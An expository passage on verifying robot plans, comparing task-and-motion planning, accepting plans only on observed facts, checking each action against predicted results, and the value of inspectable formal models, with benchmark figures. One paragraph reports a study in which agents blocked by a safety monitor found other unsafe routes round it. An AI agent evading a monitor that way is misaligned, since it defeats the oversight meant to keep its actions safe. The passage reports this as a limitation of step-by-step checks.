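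Separating task planning from motion planning causes trouble when a single true-or-false fact represents complicated geometry. Suppose a box blocks a cup, but the model lists the cup as reachable. The task planner proposes picking up the cup, and the motion planner finds no path and rejects the plan. Unless the task planner receives the reason for the rejection, it may propose the same plan again. Kim and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the robot replans endlessly and never moves.

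*Task-and-motion planning* connects the choice of actions with the planning of physical movements. In one approach, while the task planner is still choosing actions, it calls programs that propose grips, positions and collision-free paths. In another, the motion planner reports why it failed. If a box blocks the arm, for example, the task planner can add a step to move the box first. But a motion planner can run out of time even when a path exists, so the system may reject a plan that would have worked.

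Passing both checks doesn't guarantee success. A robot may have a clear path to the cabinet handle but not detect that the door is jammed until it pulls. Kim and colleagues therefore don't accept evidence about a plan, a movement or physical contact as proof of either of the others.

### Accepting a plan only on observed facts

A robot often has to plan before it has seen everything. A language model can guess that the apple is in the fridge, but if the system records the guess as a fact, a validator will approve plans that depend on it. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) avoids this by storing guesses separately from observed facts.

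The system starts with several candidate plans and lists their unconfirmed preconditions. A model estimates how likely each precondition is to hold and how uncertain that estimate is. If the estimate is uncertain or close to 50%, the robot checks the precondition by observation. Otherwise, the system discards plans that conflict with the estimate. These estimates can't help a plan pass the final check, which requires every precondition to be an observed fact or follow from observed facts.

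Looking can also produce errors, so the guarantee is a probability. If *Q* is the set of facts that the robot checked and *ε*(*p*) is the highest probability that its observation of fact *p* is wrong, then

Pr(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ *ε*(*p*), summed over all *p* in *Q*.

If five facts are checked, each with an error probability of at most 1%, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 95%. Wrong guesses don't affect this bound, since they can only waste time or remove a good plan. But the bound assumes that the initial facts are correct and that the verifier is sound for the real environment. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a door were jammed and no fact in the model described it.

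On ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the system succeeded 98.7% of the time, practically the same as the best earlier system's 98.3%. Removing the final check made a bigger difference, raising the failure rate from 2% to 9% and making the system replan about twice as often. When the system kept the check but no longer used uncertainty to decide when to look, it failed 4% of tasks.

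Success also depended on learning from earlier failures, rising from 88% in the first round to about 98% only after three or four rounds. Insisting on observed facts didn't make the system reliable from the start. Qu also notes that consistent errors in observation, such as repeatedly misreading an image, can make the system replan more often or reject plans that would work.

### Comparing each result with the expected one

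Another approach is to keep checking while the plan runs. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), a model writes up to five actions at once and predicts the result of each, except for actions that only gather information, such as looking around. After each action with a prediction, a verifier compares the prediction with what happened. If they match, the system continues to the next action; otherwise, it discards the remaining actions and the model makes a new plan.

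In one test, the model planned to put a glass cup in an oven and then heat it, but the oven was closed. A system without the check tried to move the cup, failed, then switched on the empty oven anyway and waited. The system with the check detected that the cup wasn't in the oven, where it should have been, and stopped to replan.

The main benefit was lower token use. The table shows average scores out of 100, and token use relative to a system that calls the model again before every action. EB-Habitat is a simulated household in which the model receives images instead of text.

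| | ALFWorld score | Tokens | EB-Habitat score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.81 | 1.00 | 66.94 | 1.00 |
| Several actions, no check | 83.58 | 0.57 | 56.56 | 0.38 |
| Several actions, with check | 88.56 | 0.65 | 67.77 | 0.71 |

The check recovered the performance that the system lost by planning several actions ahead, but it wasn't clearly better than looking at the new situation before every action.

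The verifier made very few mistakes when comparing text, but more when comparing images. Zhu and colleagues labelled 300 image comparisons from EB-Habitat by hand. The verifier was right in 202 of the 232 easy cases (87%), where the action had failed and nothing had changed. It was right in 44 of the 68 hard cases (65%), where the action had changed something and the verifier had to decide whether it was the expected change. A robot that has moved a cup to the wrong shelf is therefore harder to catch than one that has failed to pick it up.

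The check also comes too late to prevent damage. If the robot drops a glass, the verifier may detect the error, but the glass is already broken. Every result can also match its prediction even when the strategy is wrong. For example, a robot that builds the single tower from the mistranslated goal will get the predicted result at each step.

Step-by-step safety checks can have a similar problem. In a study described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. But in most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

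### What an inspectable model is worth

Supporters of formal methods can reply that these errors are at least visible. Anyone who reads the tower goal can see that it puts b2 on b1, change one line, and run the planner again. If the domain file lacks a fact for jammed doors, an engineer can add it once, and the planner will apply it to every later plan. When a language model judges that a plan looks fine, the engineer has no such line to correct. The model may explain its verdict, but the explanation can leave out what produced it.

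Tang and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They moved a robot's knowledge of its surroundings out of the language model's context and into a database that records objects, positions and past actions. The accuracy of that knowledge rose from 56% to 93%, and the robot's success rate at recovering from failures rose from under 5% to 95%. But the new system also checked each decision before acting and diagnosed failures afterwards, so the database alone may not explain the gains. Also, software rather than a person inspected the records.

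Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, show that a model of a game can become more accurate without becoming more useful. Their system plays unfamiliar games whose rules and goals it has to work out. It can write its theory of a game as a Python program and test it against past moves. In one version, every failed test triggered an automatic repair. This made the programs much better at reproducing observed moves, but the system scored 83.07, compared with 88.49 when the player decided when to ask for a new or repaired program.

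Each version played the 25 games only once, so the difference in scores may be partly chance. Regardless of the scores, a program can reproduce every move seen so far and still encode the wrong rule for winning. Tests against past observations can't detect this error if the goal has had no visible effect yet.

Even when people can inspect a model, they may not find its errors. Missing facts are harder to notice than wrong lines, which are visible in the text. For example, someone reading a domain file has to think of jammed doors before noticing that the file doesn't mention them.

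A controlled experiment could measure how much inspecting the formal model helps people find errors. Researchers would collect the mistakes that current language models make when translating planning requests whose correct translations are known. One group of people would receive each formal model with a back-translation, and another would receive a language model's verdict on the plan with its explanation. Both groups would have the same time to find errors, and some tasks would contain no errors so that researchers could measure false alarms. They should count wrong lines and missing facts separately.

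The groups would then correct the errors they found, and the researchers would run new tasks from the same domain. If inspection is as valuable as its supporters argue, the first group should catch more errors and its corrections should prevent failures in later tasks. If it catches no more than the second group, or finds wrong lines but overlooks missing facts, a readable model offers much less protection than it seems to. Running the plans on real robots would also measure the share of failures caused by something no one had thought to put in the model.
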